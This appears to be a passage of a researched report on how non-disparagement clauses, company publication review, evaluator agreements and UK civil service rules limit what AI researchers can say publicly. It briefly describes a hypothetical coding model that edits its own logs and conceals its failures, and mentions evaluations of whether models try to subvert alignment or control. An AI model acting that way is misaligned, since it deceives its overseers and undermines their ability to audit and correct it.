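Newspapers had covered both contracts at length, and Liguori had worked on neither. Her main criticism, that Google should not sell AI to these customers, was an opinion about public facts. A confidentiality agreement would hardly have applied to it, but the non-disparagement clause covered it completely. Some of what she has said since is inside information. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), an openDemocracy interview, records her account of posting news articles about Nimbus in internal channels and finding them deleted if they contained the word "genocide". The company cited a policy against aggressive language.

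Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". She spoke anyway, and had encouraged others to do the same in an earlier interview for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), where she distinguished "our perception of the boundaries" from "the real boundaries".

Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. On 3 November The Washington Post reported that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion about them, some comparing the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. The newspaper had examined one contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The employees said the clause could stop researchers from warning the public about the technology they build. Nobody outside Google knows how many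 people the clause binds.

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google also removed the post-employment ban from new recruits' contracts. It did not change existing staff's contracts, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported.

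A new recruit can therefore criticise Google after leaving, but apparently still not while she works there. A researcher who joined in 2023 still has a lifetime clause, although an executive has given an assurance that Google will not use it after she leaves. English courts can stop a company from going back on an assurance that someone has relied on, so she would have an argument if Google sued. Google could remove the uncertainty by giving each employee a short signed release, which is close to what the protesting staff have asked for. British whistleblowing law overrides such clauses for some disclosures, but not for criticism in general.

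### How an unused clause can keep people quiet

OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Google says it will not enforce its clause against employees who leave, and lawyers doubt that a court would uphold some of these terms. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who concluded that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Companies also copy old contract language without much thought, which may explain the clause, but its effect on a nervous employee is similar either way.

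If a former employee with $2 million of vested equity wants to publish an essay criticizing the company, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will find a way to take the equity, her expected loss is $100,000. She also has to pay a lawyer to read the agreement before she publishes, and much more if the company sues, even if she wins.

Almost all of the essay's benefit goes to other people. If it is worth one dollar each to 10 million readers and citizens, its total value is $10 million, a hundred times her expected cost, but her own share is one dollar. She might publish out of duty or because she wants the attention, but she is better off financially if she keeps quiet.

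The $100,000 figure applies if she cares only about the average outcome. Most people are risk-averse and would pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. Economists often model this by assuming that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the table shows the most she would pay to remove the risk, depending on what she owns besides the equity.

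| Chance of losing the $2 million | Average loss | Most she would pay if she has $400,000 elsewhere | Most she would pay if she has $20 million elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $206,000 | $105,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $43,000 | $21,000 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $4,300 | $2,100 |

Because most of her wealth is in the equity, the threat deters her about twice as much as the simple sum suggests. For a rich founder, it adds almost nothing. Such a clause therefore puts the most pressure on ordinary researchers who have worked at one company for a few years and cannot yet sell their shares. People bound by OpenAI's agreement were worse off than the table implies, because it also made them liable for unlimited damages.

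The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. She will act on her own estimate, and the secrecy of the OpenAI agreement made it hard to form a good one because she could not ask former colleagues whether they had signed, what their lawyers had told them, or whether the company had ever punished anyone. A public promise not to enforce the agreement helps by lowering her estimate. If it falls from 5% to 0.1%, her expected cost falls to $2,000, which may be less than a lawyer would charge to check the promise.

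A new chief executive or a buyer could also decide not to honor an old assurance, especially an informal one, and a lifetime clause leaves decades for that to happen. Another AI company might hesitate to hire a researcher who broke a promise to her last employer, whether or not a court would enforce it.

Barnes's experience partly contradicts this account. She wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Signing it still had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who honors agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. If others think as she does, a clause can silence scrupulous people who do not fear a lawsuit while doing little to restrain those who take promises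 lightly.

She thought other pressures on lab staff were stronger. In her experience, the main ones were confidentiality agreements, a company's informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. All of these would remain if every non-disparagement clause were removed. A company could still stop inviting a critic to collaborate, for example, without breaking any agreement.

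### Canaries

While OpenAI's agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was not allowed to voice them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy in which former staff who were free to criticise the company would say so publicly and the organisers would record their names. As more did so, the silence of other former staff would become more conspicuous.

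The idea comes from the warrant canary. Some internet companies publish a statement that the government has never secretly ordered them to hand over customers' data. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement, and readers who notice can infer that it received one without the company disclosing it. The OpenAI version relies on people who can speak to provide indirect evidence about those who cannot, and it does not require anyone to make a statement in advance.

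The organisers listed more than 500 people who might have signed OpenAI's agreement, when only five had publicly said they had been released from it. Several people on the list had moved into testing or regulating AI, including the chief technology officer of UK AISI and the head of safety at its American counterpart. The organisers had no evidence that either was still bound by the agreement, and asked them to say if they were not. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's research director, said he had never signed, and the organisers removed him from the list.

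One person who replied to the post doubted that this mattered much for officials, who already avoid attacking individual companies so as not to look partisan. Another answered that on the rare occasion an official has to criticise a company, an undisclosed personal reason to hold back is a serious problem. The second argument is stronger for anyone whose job includes testing that company's models, because a minister reading the results would want to know that the tester could lose money by criticising the developer.

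A former employee's silence is stronger evidence that they are still bound by a non-disparagement clause when more of those who are free say so. Suppose that 30% of former staff are still bound and all of them stay silent. If 10% of the others announce that they are free, the chance that a silent person is bound rises only from 30% to about 32%. If 90% do, it rises to about 81%. There were only five announcements from a list of 500, so silence was very weak evidence.

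People who were free to speak had many reasons not to say so. Some may never have seen the post, and some may have wanted to avoid attention. Others, like the man who wrote to human resources, may have been unsure whether they could mention the agreement at all. It would be unfair to infer guilt or fear from any one person's silence.

Publicly stating "I am under no non-disparagement agreement" is more useful than saying nothing, but the statement has limits. The person may still have a strict confidentiality agreement, unsold shares and friends at the company. The statement also goes out of date if she later signs a settlement, so it needs a date and regular renewal. A company could anticipate such statements by writing its next agreement to forbid signatories from discussing whether they have signed. Still, once a person has made the statement, her later silence about a bad decision at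 her old company is a little more informative, because a non-disparagement clause can no longer be the reason for it.

### The employer's case

Employers have reasonable grounds for wanting these clauses. Former employees speak with an authority that ordinary critics lack, and some leave angry. The company often cannot respond without revealing private or confidential information. Suing for defamation is slow and expensive, and it usually requires a false statement of fact, so it does little about exaggerated or one-sided stories.

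Non-disparagement clauses also help people settle disputes. A company has less reason to pay a departing employee who can take the money and keep arguing in the press. She may prefer a mutual clause and a larger payment to a year in court. If she has a lawyer, enough time and a real choice, it is hard to say she has been wronged. In 2024, one lawyer who drafts exit agreements defended non-disparagement terms as something anyone receiving equity should expect, though the lawyer thought seven days was far too short.

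This argument works well for a negotiated settlement but poorly for the agreements that caused the trouble. OpenAI's former staff got no new money in return for their silence, and their deadline made it hard to get advice. DeepMind's recruits signed before there was any dispute. The worry about false accusations is also a weaker justification than it seems, since the law already gives companies a remedy for those. The clause adds power over true statements and honest opinions, including the ones a company would find most embarrassing.

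The public also has an interest in these agreements, and nobody represents it when they are signed. Customers can judge a restaurant's food by tasting it, even if the restaurant has paid a former waiter not to criticize it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how carefully a company trains and tests an AI model, so they rely more on the opinions of people who have worked there, even when those people discuss only published facts.

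A company could protect most of its legitimate interests with a narrower clause. It might cover only personal abuse and knowingly false statements, end after a year or two, bind the company as well, and exempt any statement about risks to the public. The parties would still argue over what counts as a risk. Liguori considers the military use of AI a danger in itself and has argued that AI is most dangerous when it works exactly as its makers intended. Google might call that a political disagreement with its choice of customers, so she couldn't be sure that an exemption limited to "safety" applied to her. Extending the exemption to all matters of public concern would mean the clause restricted little besides gossip about colleagues.

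## Company review of research before publication

Non-disparagement clauses mostly affect people who have left a company or are about to. Current researchers encounter publication review much sooner, because they usually need approval before showing outsiders a paper, blog post or conference talk. Governments use prepublication review mainly to protect classified material, but a company writes and interprets its own approval rules and can change them without telling outsiders.

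### How a paper gets approved

AI companies seldom publish their rules for reviewing research, so outsiders know them mainly from leaked messages and former staff. Typically, the author sends a draft to her manager, and someone checks it for trade secrets, personal data and inventions the company may want to patent. If the subject is sensitive, the draft also goes to the lawyers, the policy team or the press office. If the reviewers disagree, a senior research manager decides.

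Suppose Ines, the hypothetical researcher, writes a paper on the coding model that edited its own logs. A security engineer objects that the logs show how the company arranges its servers. A specialist in misuse points out that the paper describes how to trigger the behaviour. The head of the coding product does not want rivals to copy a test that took months to build. A lawyer expects the paper to be used against the company in court if a customer loses data, and the press office is worried about bad coverage.

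The first two objections protect people outside the company. The lawyer and the press office mostly worry about what happens to the company if readers believe a true finding. Ines may never learn which objection decided the matter, because a reviewer is more comfortable writing "security" on a form than "embarrassing", and "security" is also accurate if the logs expose the servers.

After a refusal, Ines can cut the parts the company objected to and resubmit the paper, or appeal to someone more senior. Co-authors at a university can sometimes publish without her, but they cannot simply take her data, which normally belongs to the company. If she resigns, her confidentiality agreement still covers the results, and whistleblower law is unlikely to help her publish them.

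A company can also keep a finding from readers without blocking the paper. It can delay publication until most customers have moved to a newer model, or soften the text, so that "the model concealed its failures" becomes "logging was sometimes inconsistent". Researchers may also avoid a topic after seeing what happened to a colleague's paper. A blocked or softened paper leaves an earlier draft as evidence, but a study that nobody started leaves almost no trace, so this avoidance is easy to allege and very hard to prove.

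### Google in 2020

Google provides the best-documented examples of softening and blocking. In 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review to its ordinary checks on papers. In December of that year, Reuters, which had seen internal web pages about the policy, reported that researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying topics such as face analysis or categorizing people by race, gender or political affiliation. Other sensitive topics included China, the oil industry and content recommendation systems, on which YouTube depends. Because the consultation came before the research, it could prevent studies from starting as well as block papers.

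Reuters also reported that a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft included concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and fairness, and it did not credit the Google researchers who had worked on it. Google declined to comment to Reuters.

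Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left earlier that month in a dispute over a paper on large language models. The paper argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text and produce fluent writing without understanding it. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how they had reached the decision, and said that if Google did not explain, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

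Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before an outside deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, answered that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. If that was common, Dean could have been right about the paper's faults, and Google could still have held an author it found difficult to an unusually strict standard.

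Google failed to block the paper. Gebru's outside co-authors published it in March 2021, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers than it would otherwise have had. Google told its staff that it would change how it reviewed research. An author without Gebru's reputation or outside co-authors would have been much less likely to get the same result, and other researchers at Google had seen the consequences for her.

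### Google DeepMind and Meta

By 2025 companies were giving competition as a reason for reviewing papers more strictly. In 2017 Google had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing.

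Some of those staff also said DeepMind had become more reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals' models. One said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. If so, DeepMind withheld a finding that OpenAI's customers might have wanted. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, saying it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

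A six-month wait to publish a new training method slows other scientists somewhat and has very little effect on the public. Delaying a warning that long can be serious, because a company may release a model, sell it to millions of people and replace it in that time. The reported embargo was aimed at methods. It may also have covered safety findings, depending on how reviewers read the word "strategic", and DeepMind has not published its definition.

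Meta made a similar change that autumn at its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which had long been known for sharing its work. The Information reported that FAIR's papers now needed an additional review, and that some researchers saw this as a loss of freedom. Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute more to its products and spend less time on publishing, which can help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, was so bothered that he told colleagues he might resign as its chief scientist, according to two people. He left Meta at the end of the year to start a company, though he also had other disagreements with Meta's direction.

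The report about FAIR described a rule change but did not identify any blocked paper. It is stronger evidence that researchers disliked the change than that Meta hid a risk.

### OpenAI's policy researchers and economists

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* recalls that when he left in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI's outputs were now "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. His farewell post was milder than that headline, as he accepted that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own limits, but he left because they had become too much for him and he wanted to be more independent.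 OpenAI said it supported his decision. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and moving its staff elsewhere.

Brundage described a constraint that grows as a company becomes better known. When journalists and governments treat every paper by an employee as a statement of company policy, more departments have a reason to read it before publication, and each can ask for changes. He did not say that OpenAI had suppressed a particular result.

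Authors can face pressure even when they don't need approval to publish. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper at a university research centre that implicitly criticised the company. Sam Altman rebuked her for it, as Fortune noted when Brundage left. He reportedly argued that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight, which is true but would also have made it useful to readers.

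In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy. Four people told the magazine anonymously that this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September and later joined METR.

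eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) explains that Cunningham's parting message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo turned this into the stronger claim that the team was already working more or less as an advocacy arm.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on the company's internal messaging system that hard subjects were not off limits, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. A generous reading is that Kwon wanted economists who find a problem to help solve it too, but an economist who had finished a paper with bleak findings might reasonably conclude that publication would have to wait for a solution. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research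 and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

A larger team can still publish selectively, so the denial does not answer the whole accusation. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, who managed OpenAI's public and political relations, and that arrangement is a reason for concern regardless of anyone's intentions. But WIRED's sources did not publicly identify a finished study that OpenAI had refused to release. In the month Cunningham left, the company published GDPval, which compared AI models with human professionals across 44 occupations. The best models came close to the professionals on many tasks, and OpenAI reported that a model from its rival Anthropic did best. The allegation that OpenAI had grown more guarded is plausible, but the public evidence does not show how many findings it withheld.

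### What outside evaluators may publish

The most detailed publication terms that AI companies made public in 2026 apply to outside assessors. In September, OpenAI issued principles for independent assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI and Anthropic then let evaluators work inside their companies, under different rules about what they could say afterwards.

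Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything itself because some information could help attackers and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their own conclusions. It cannot veto a report by METR, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance.

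On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish some findings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have explained their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

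| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Six staff for four months | Approved staff on site for six weeks |
| What the company may ask to remove | Material in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
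| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether the removal was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Two of OpenAI's terms go further than redaction. Apollo Research cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

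If an assessor at Transluce found Ines's 40 edited logs in an internal model, the committee would therefore hear about them but the public would not. The rule has a commercial purpose, since a report on an unreleased model reveals a company's plans to its rivals. But a company can use a model internally for months, and outsiders have no other way to test it during that time.

### What Anthropic removed

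A company can remove much of the evidence from a report without blocking its publication, as METR's first large report after the October announcement shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on better AI. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

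METR says the company's right to redact this report covered "any non-public information", which is far broader than the preset categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though the two statements may refer to different agreements. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

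The same project found something close to softening in Anthropic's public risk report from August, which described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR also read had a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

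Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public version sounded more certain than the private one, on a question where a factor of two mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

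On 27 November, the British House of Commons business committee requested an unredacted copy of METR's report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify.

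The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that commercial information might have to stay out of the published report, but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information is what competitors would learn from it, so its case for refusing the committee depends on how likely the committee is to leak it.

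### Evaluators in place of staff

Evaluators can sometimes give a warning that staff cannot. An Anthropic employee who had read both versions of the August report would probably have broken her confidentiality agreement by telling a newspaper that the private version's conclusions were less certain. METR said so publicly, with Anthropic's permission and enough access for readers to take it seriously. It did so while depending on Anthropic for that access, which is some evidence that dependence does not always make evaluators timid.

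Evaluators mostly answer questions that they and the company have agreed on in advance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four, all about whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. An employee may notice something nobody thought to ask about, such as a manager who overrules a tester to meet a launch date. Evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look, because an employee may know which server holds the relevant file.

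The rules on talking to staff matter as much as the rules on publishing. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. If an OpenAI employee contacts Apollo Research without the company's advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

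OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen them over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting the company's statement on things they learn informally. That process sounds reasonable in NPR's account, and it would keep office rumours out of a technical report. But it gives an anxious employee little help, because her employer would learn that someone had talked, and she would remember the October dismissals.

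The importance of redactions also varies between reports. Lucas Sato, who worked on METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, said METR had removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts had changed neither the conclusions nor the tone, and he thought company review was reasonable for a document that nobody intended as formal oversight. Redactions matter more in the November report on Anthropic, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see.

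### What readers can infer from a filtered record

Readers can see where text has been redacted, and METR could describe what was missing. But when a company refuses to publish a staff paper, readers usually do not know that the paper exists. They may then misjudge how often problems occur, even if every published paper is accurate.

Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 studies of its models, ten with reassuring results and ten with unfavourable ones. The company publishes all the reassuring studies but only four of the unfavourable ones. Readers see 14 papers, of which four (29%) are unfavourable, although 50% of the completed studies were.

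A sceptical reader may guess that the company has held something back, but she cannot tell how much. The table shows five companies that would all publish the same 14 papers if each published every favourable study.

| Share of unfavourable studies the company publishes | Unfavourable studies completed | All studies completed | True unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 14 | 29% |
| 80% | 5 | 15 | 33% |
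| 40% | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 10% | 40 | 50 | 80% |

To tell which row she is in, she needs to know how much more likely the company is to publish a favourable study than an unfavourable one, and she can't learn that by reading the papers more closely. The true odds of an unfavourable result equal the published odds multiplied by the publication rate for favourable studies and divided by the rate for unfavourable ones. Here the published odds are 4 to 10, or 0.4. The company published all of the favourable studies and 40% of the unfavourable ones, so the true odds are 0.4 × 1 / 0.4, or 1 to 1, which is the true 50%. If the company had refused 60% of both kinds, it would have published four of each, and readers would have got the proportion right.

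Selective publication also distorts comparisons. Suppose a second company completes 20 studies, finds eight unfavourable and publishes everything. Of its published studies, 40% are unfavourable, against 29% for the first company, so the more open company looks worse although its models did better. Its managers will notice, and they may add an approval step for next year's papers.

In an example from medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues in 2008 compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and the companies and researchers had published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive. Turner's team could calculate this only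 because the FDA's list included trials regardless of their results.

AI companies have no equivalent list for their internal research. They could publish a log of every paper they refuse, delay or substantially change, with the date, general subject and reason. A count alone would help a little. If the first company disclosed six refusals, readers would know that between four and ten of its 20 studies (20% to 50%) were unfavourable. To narrow that range further, the log would have to record whether each result was favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The author should have a say in that classification, since her managers have an obvious reason to call an unfavourable result neutral.

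A published log of refused papers could leak secrets, because an attacker might learn from an entry such as "refused: new method for disabling safeguards" that such a method exists. An outsider could instead read the refused papers in confidence, check the reasons for refusal, and publish only totals. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

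Companies could also keep their figures low by discouraging authors before they submit anything. To prevent this, the log would have to record each study's question when the study begins, as medical registers do, before anyone knows the answer. Outsiders could then spot a study that never appeared, and could compare a softened paper with the question it set out to answer. They would still miss studies that researchers decided not to propose. If five unproposed studies would have had unfavourable results, the true share in the first example would be 15 of 25, or 60%, but a complete log would still show 50%.

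## Civil service neutrality at government AI institutes

Publication review at an AI company mainly protects the company, whereas most of the rules on what UK AISI's researchers say in public exist so that ministers of any party can rely on the same officials.

The UK government's Civil Service Code treats impartiality as two duties. The general duty is to act solely on the merits of each case, as a tester does by holding every company's model to the same standard. The political duty is to serve governments of any party equally and to remain trustworthy to future ones, and this is the duty that limits public comment. A researcher who tells newspapers that the technology secretary is reckless might still run honest tests, but the minister would have reason to doubt the researcher's advice.

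Other parts of the code support a researcher with bad news. Officials must set out the facts truthfully, must not knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament "or others", and must not ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice. A minister therefore cannot properly tell her to write that a model failed a test it passed. These duties cover the truth of what she says but don't oblige the institute to publish it, so a true and alarming result could stay inside government without anyone breaking the code.

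### Opinions, permission and findings

The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to clear public statements about their work, with no exception for scientific findings. The UK government's *CSMC April 2015* (2015) exempts papers in learned journals from needing the head of department's approval for copyright arrangements, but they still need clearance. Officials also need a minister's authorisation to speak to the media, unless the department has agreed a delegation, which can cover whole blocks of posts.

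Scientists objected to the authorisation rule when ministers announced it in March 2015. The Science Media Centre (2015), which helps journalists find scientists to interview, published a letter to the responsible minister warning that publicly employed scientists would be unable to answer reporters in time.

The Management Code bars senior officials from discussing national political controversies in speeches, articles or letters to the press. The UK government's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) places Grades 6 and 7, the two grades below the Senior Civil Service, in the same restricted group. More junior office staff must avoid commenting on controversies within their own ministers' responsibilities. UK AISI belongs to the department responsible for AI policy, so this rule covers most of what its researchers know about.

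The AI Security Institute's job advert does not list civil service grades, but the base salaries for its three highest technical levels are £61,620 or £74,605. These look similar to what departments pay at Grades 7 and 6, so the institute's experienced researchers are probably in the restricted group. A junior researcher could ask for permission, which departments should normally refuse only for sensitive posts. Sensitive posts include those that involve advising ministers closely, working on national security or regularly speaking for the government to companies, and many jobs at the institute fit at least one of these descriptions.

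The UK government's *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014) applies the same principles to personal accounts as to official ones. It tells officials to avoid politically controversial issues altogether and not to comment on government policy without authorisation. For unclear cases, it advises, "If in doubt, don't post it". An inappropriate post can lead to dismissal.

| Rule | Effect on opinions | Effect on scientific findings | Can permission lift it? |
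|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance of publications and talks | Covers opinions that draw on official work | Covers all findings from official work | Yes |
| Authorisation of media contact | Covers any contact | Covers any contact | Yes, from a minister or through a delegation |
| Limits on political activity | Bar senior staff from discussing national political controversies | None, if the finding carries no political view | For junior staff |
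| General election rules | Limit commentary on statistics and research to basic facts | Can delay controversial new research | In emergencies and some approved cases |
| Rules on later jobs | Can stop a former official lobbying the government | None, though confidentiality continues | Yes, often with conditions |

### Elections and later jobs

During a general election campaign, officials must avoid competing with candidates for public attention. Under the 2024 guidance, they were to decline events where they might be asked about future policy or matters of public controversy. Departments could still publish regular statistics if they had already announced the exact day. They had to postpone or abandon one-off surveys and other research that might cause controversy, and officials could add only "the most basic factual clarification" to what they released.

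It is unclear how far this applies to tests of AI models. The guidance extends its principles for statistics to social research and "other government analytical services", and a cyber evaluation is not obviously either of these. A cautious manager would probably apply the rules anyway. In an emergency, departments may still use their websites and social media accounts to inform the public, so a warning would not have to wait until the campaign ended if ministers and officials agreed that it was urgent.

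The AI Security Institute's blog provides a rough test of how much elections affect what it publishes. It lists no posts between 20 May and 23 August 2024, a gap of 95 days, compared with a longest gap of 33 days in the previous three months. The election rules took effect on 25 May and the UK voted on 4 July, so the rules could account for about six weeks of the gap. A new government settling in might explain some of the rest, but the institute has given no reason, and it was then a young organisation that published little.

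Devolved and local elections have had no visible effect on UK AISI's publishing. For the Scottish, Welsh and local elections of 7 May 2026, the UK government's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) asked for particular care over announcements that could affect the campaigns, but otherwise let government business continue. UK AISI published six posts in the three weeks before the vote, including an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

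Cautious press offices can extend such rules to people they were never meant to cover. Fox (2024), in *Pre election period*, recalled that universities had been telling their scientists not to speak to the media during campaigns, until the Cabinet Office made clear that this was wrong. The 2026 guidance exempts independent academics, including those who hold a non-executive role in a public body. But academics on loan to the civil service must follow its rules for the length of the loan. Two professors who know the same model about equally well could therefore have very different freedom to discuss it, depending on their contracts.

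After leaving, an official no longer has to be politically impartial, but the government may place conditions on her next job. The Management Code's rules on outside appointments apply for two years to senior civil servants and normally for one year to everyone else. Below the top ranks, an official needs approval only in certain circumstances, such as when she has had official dealings with her new employer in the past two years or has seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Both circumstances will often apply to a UK AISI tester who moves to an AI company.

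When an official leaves for a new employer, the department can impose a waiting period, keep her off certain work or ban her from lobbying the government for that employer. These conditions mostly prevent conflicts of interest, and none of them stops her from publishing an opinion. If a former UK AISI director joined a charity that campaigns for a pause in AI development, a lobbying ban could stop him from pressing ministers for the pause in private, but he could still call for it in a newspaper.

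### The 2025 restrictions on public speaking

*The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public*, published in June 2025, reported that the prime minister's communications team had privately banned officials from speaking at events with question-and-answer sessions or where the media were expected. In it, Hannah White, director of the Institute for Government, and Alex Thomas, who leads its work on the civil service, accepted that ministers should be the government's main voice. But they argued that ministers cannot attend every specialist meeting, that officials often know the details better, and that officials learn from the questions they receive. They also admitted that their think tank, which hosts such events, had an interest in the matter.

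The government said its position was not new. In a written answer on 3 July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025), a Cabinet Office minister said the government had approved public activity case by case for several years. She said informal guidance existed to help with these decisions and there were no plans to publish it. According to Civil Service World's *Former top civil servants sign letter urging ministers to withdraw guidance*, former officials and commentators wrote to The Times asking ministers to withdraw the guidance, which they said was causing confusion.

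The government then relaxed its position in stages. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) reported that the head of the civil service had confirmed that officials could still take questions from specialist audiences and that "scientific and medical experts" could continue their public and media work. In October another minister wrote that it was important for civil servants to speak about matters they were responsible for, though events with journalists present might need further approval.

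White and Thomas called this "an encouraging return to common sense" but said the government "still needs to be less defensive". They cited a recent defence conference where officers and officials had to keep switching between speaking on and off the record. They also wondered whether the Management Code itself needed revising because it encouraged an inward-looking civil service.

A UK AISI researcher is presumably a scientific expert for this purpose. But the assurance came in a letter interpreting unpublished guidance, so an outsider cannot check how the guidance applies to her. She also cannot rely on the academic freedom that the government promises its independent scientific advisers. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* excludes civil servants who give scientific advice, because other codes cover them.

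### Three statements by one researcher

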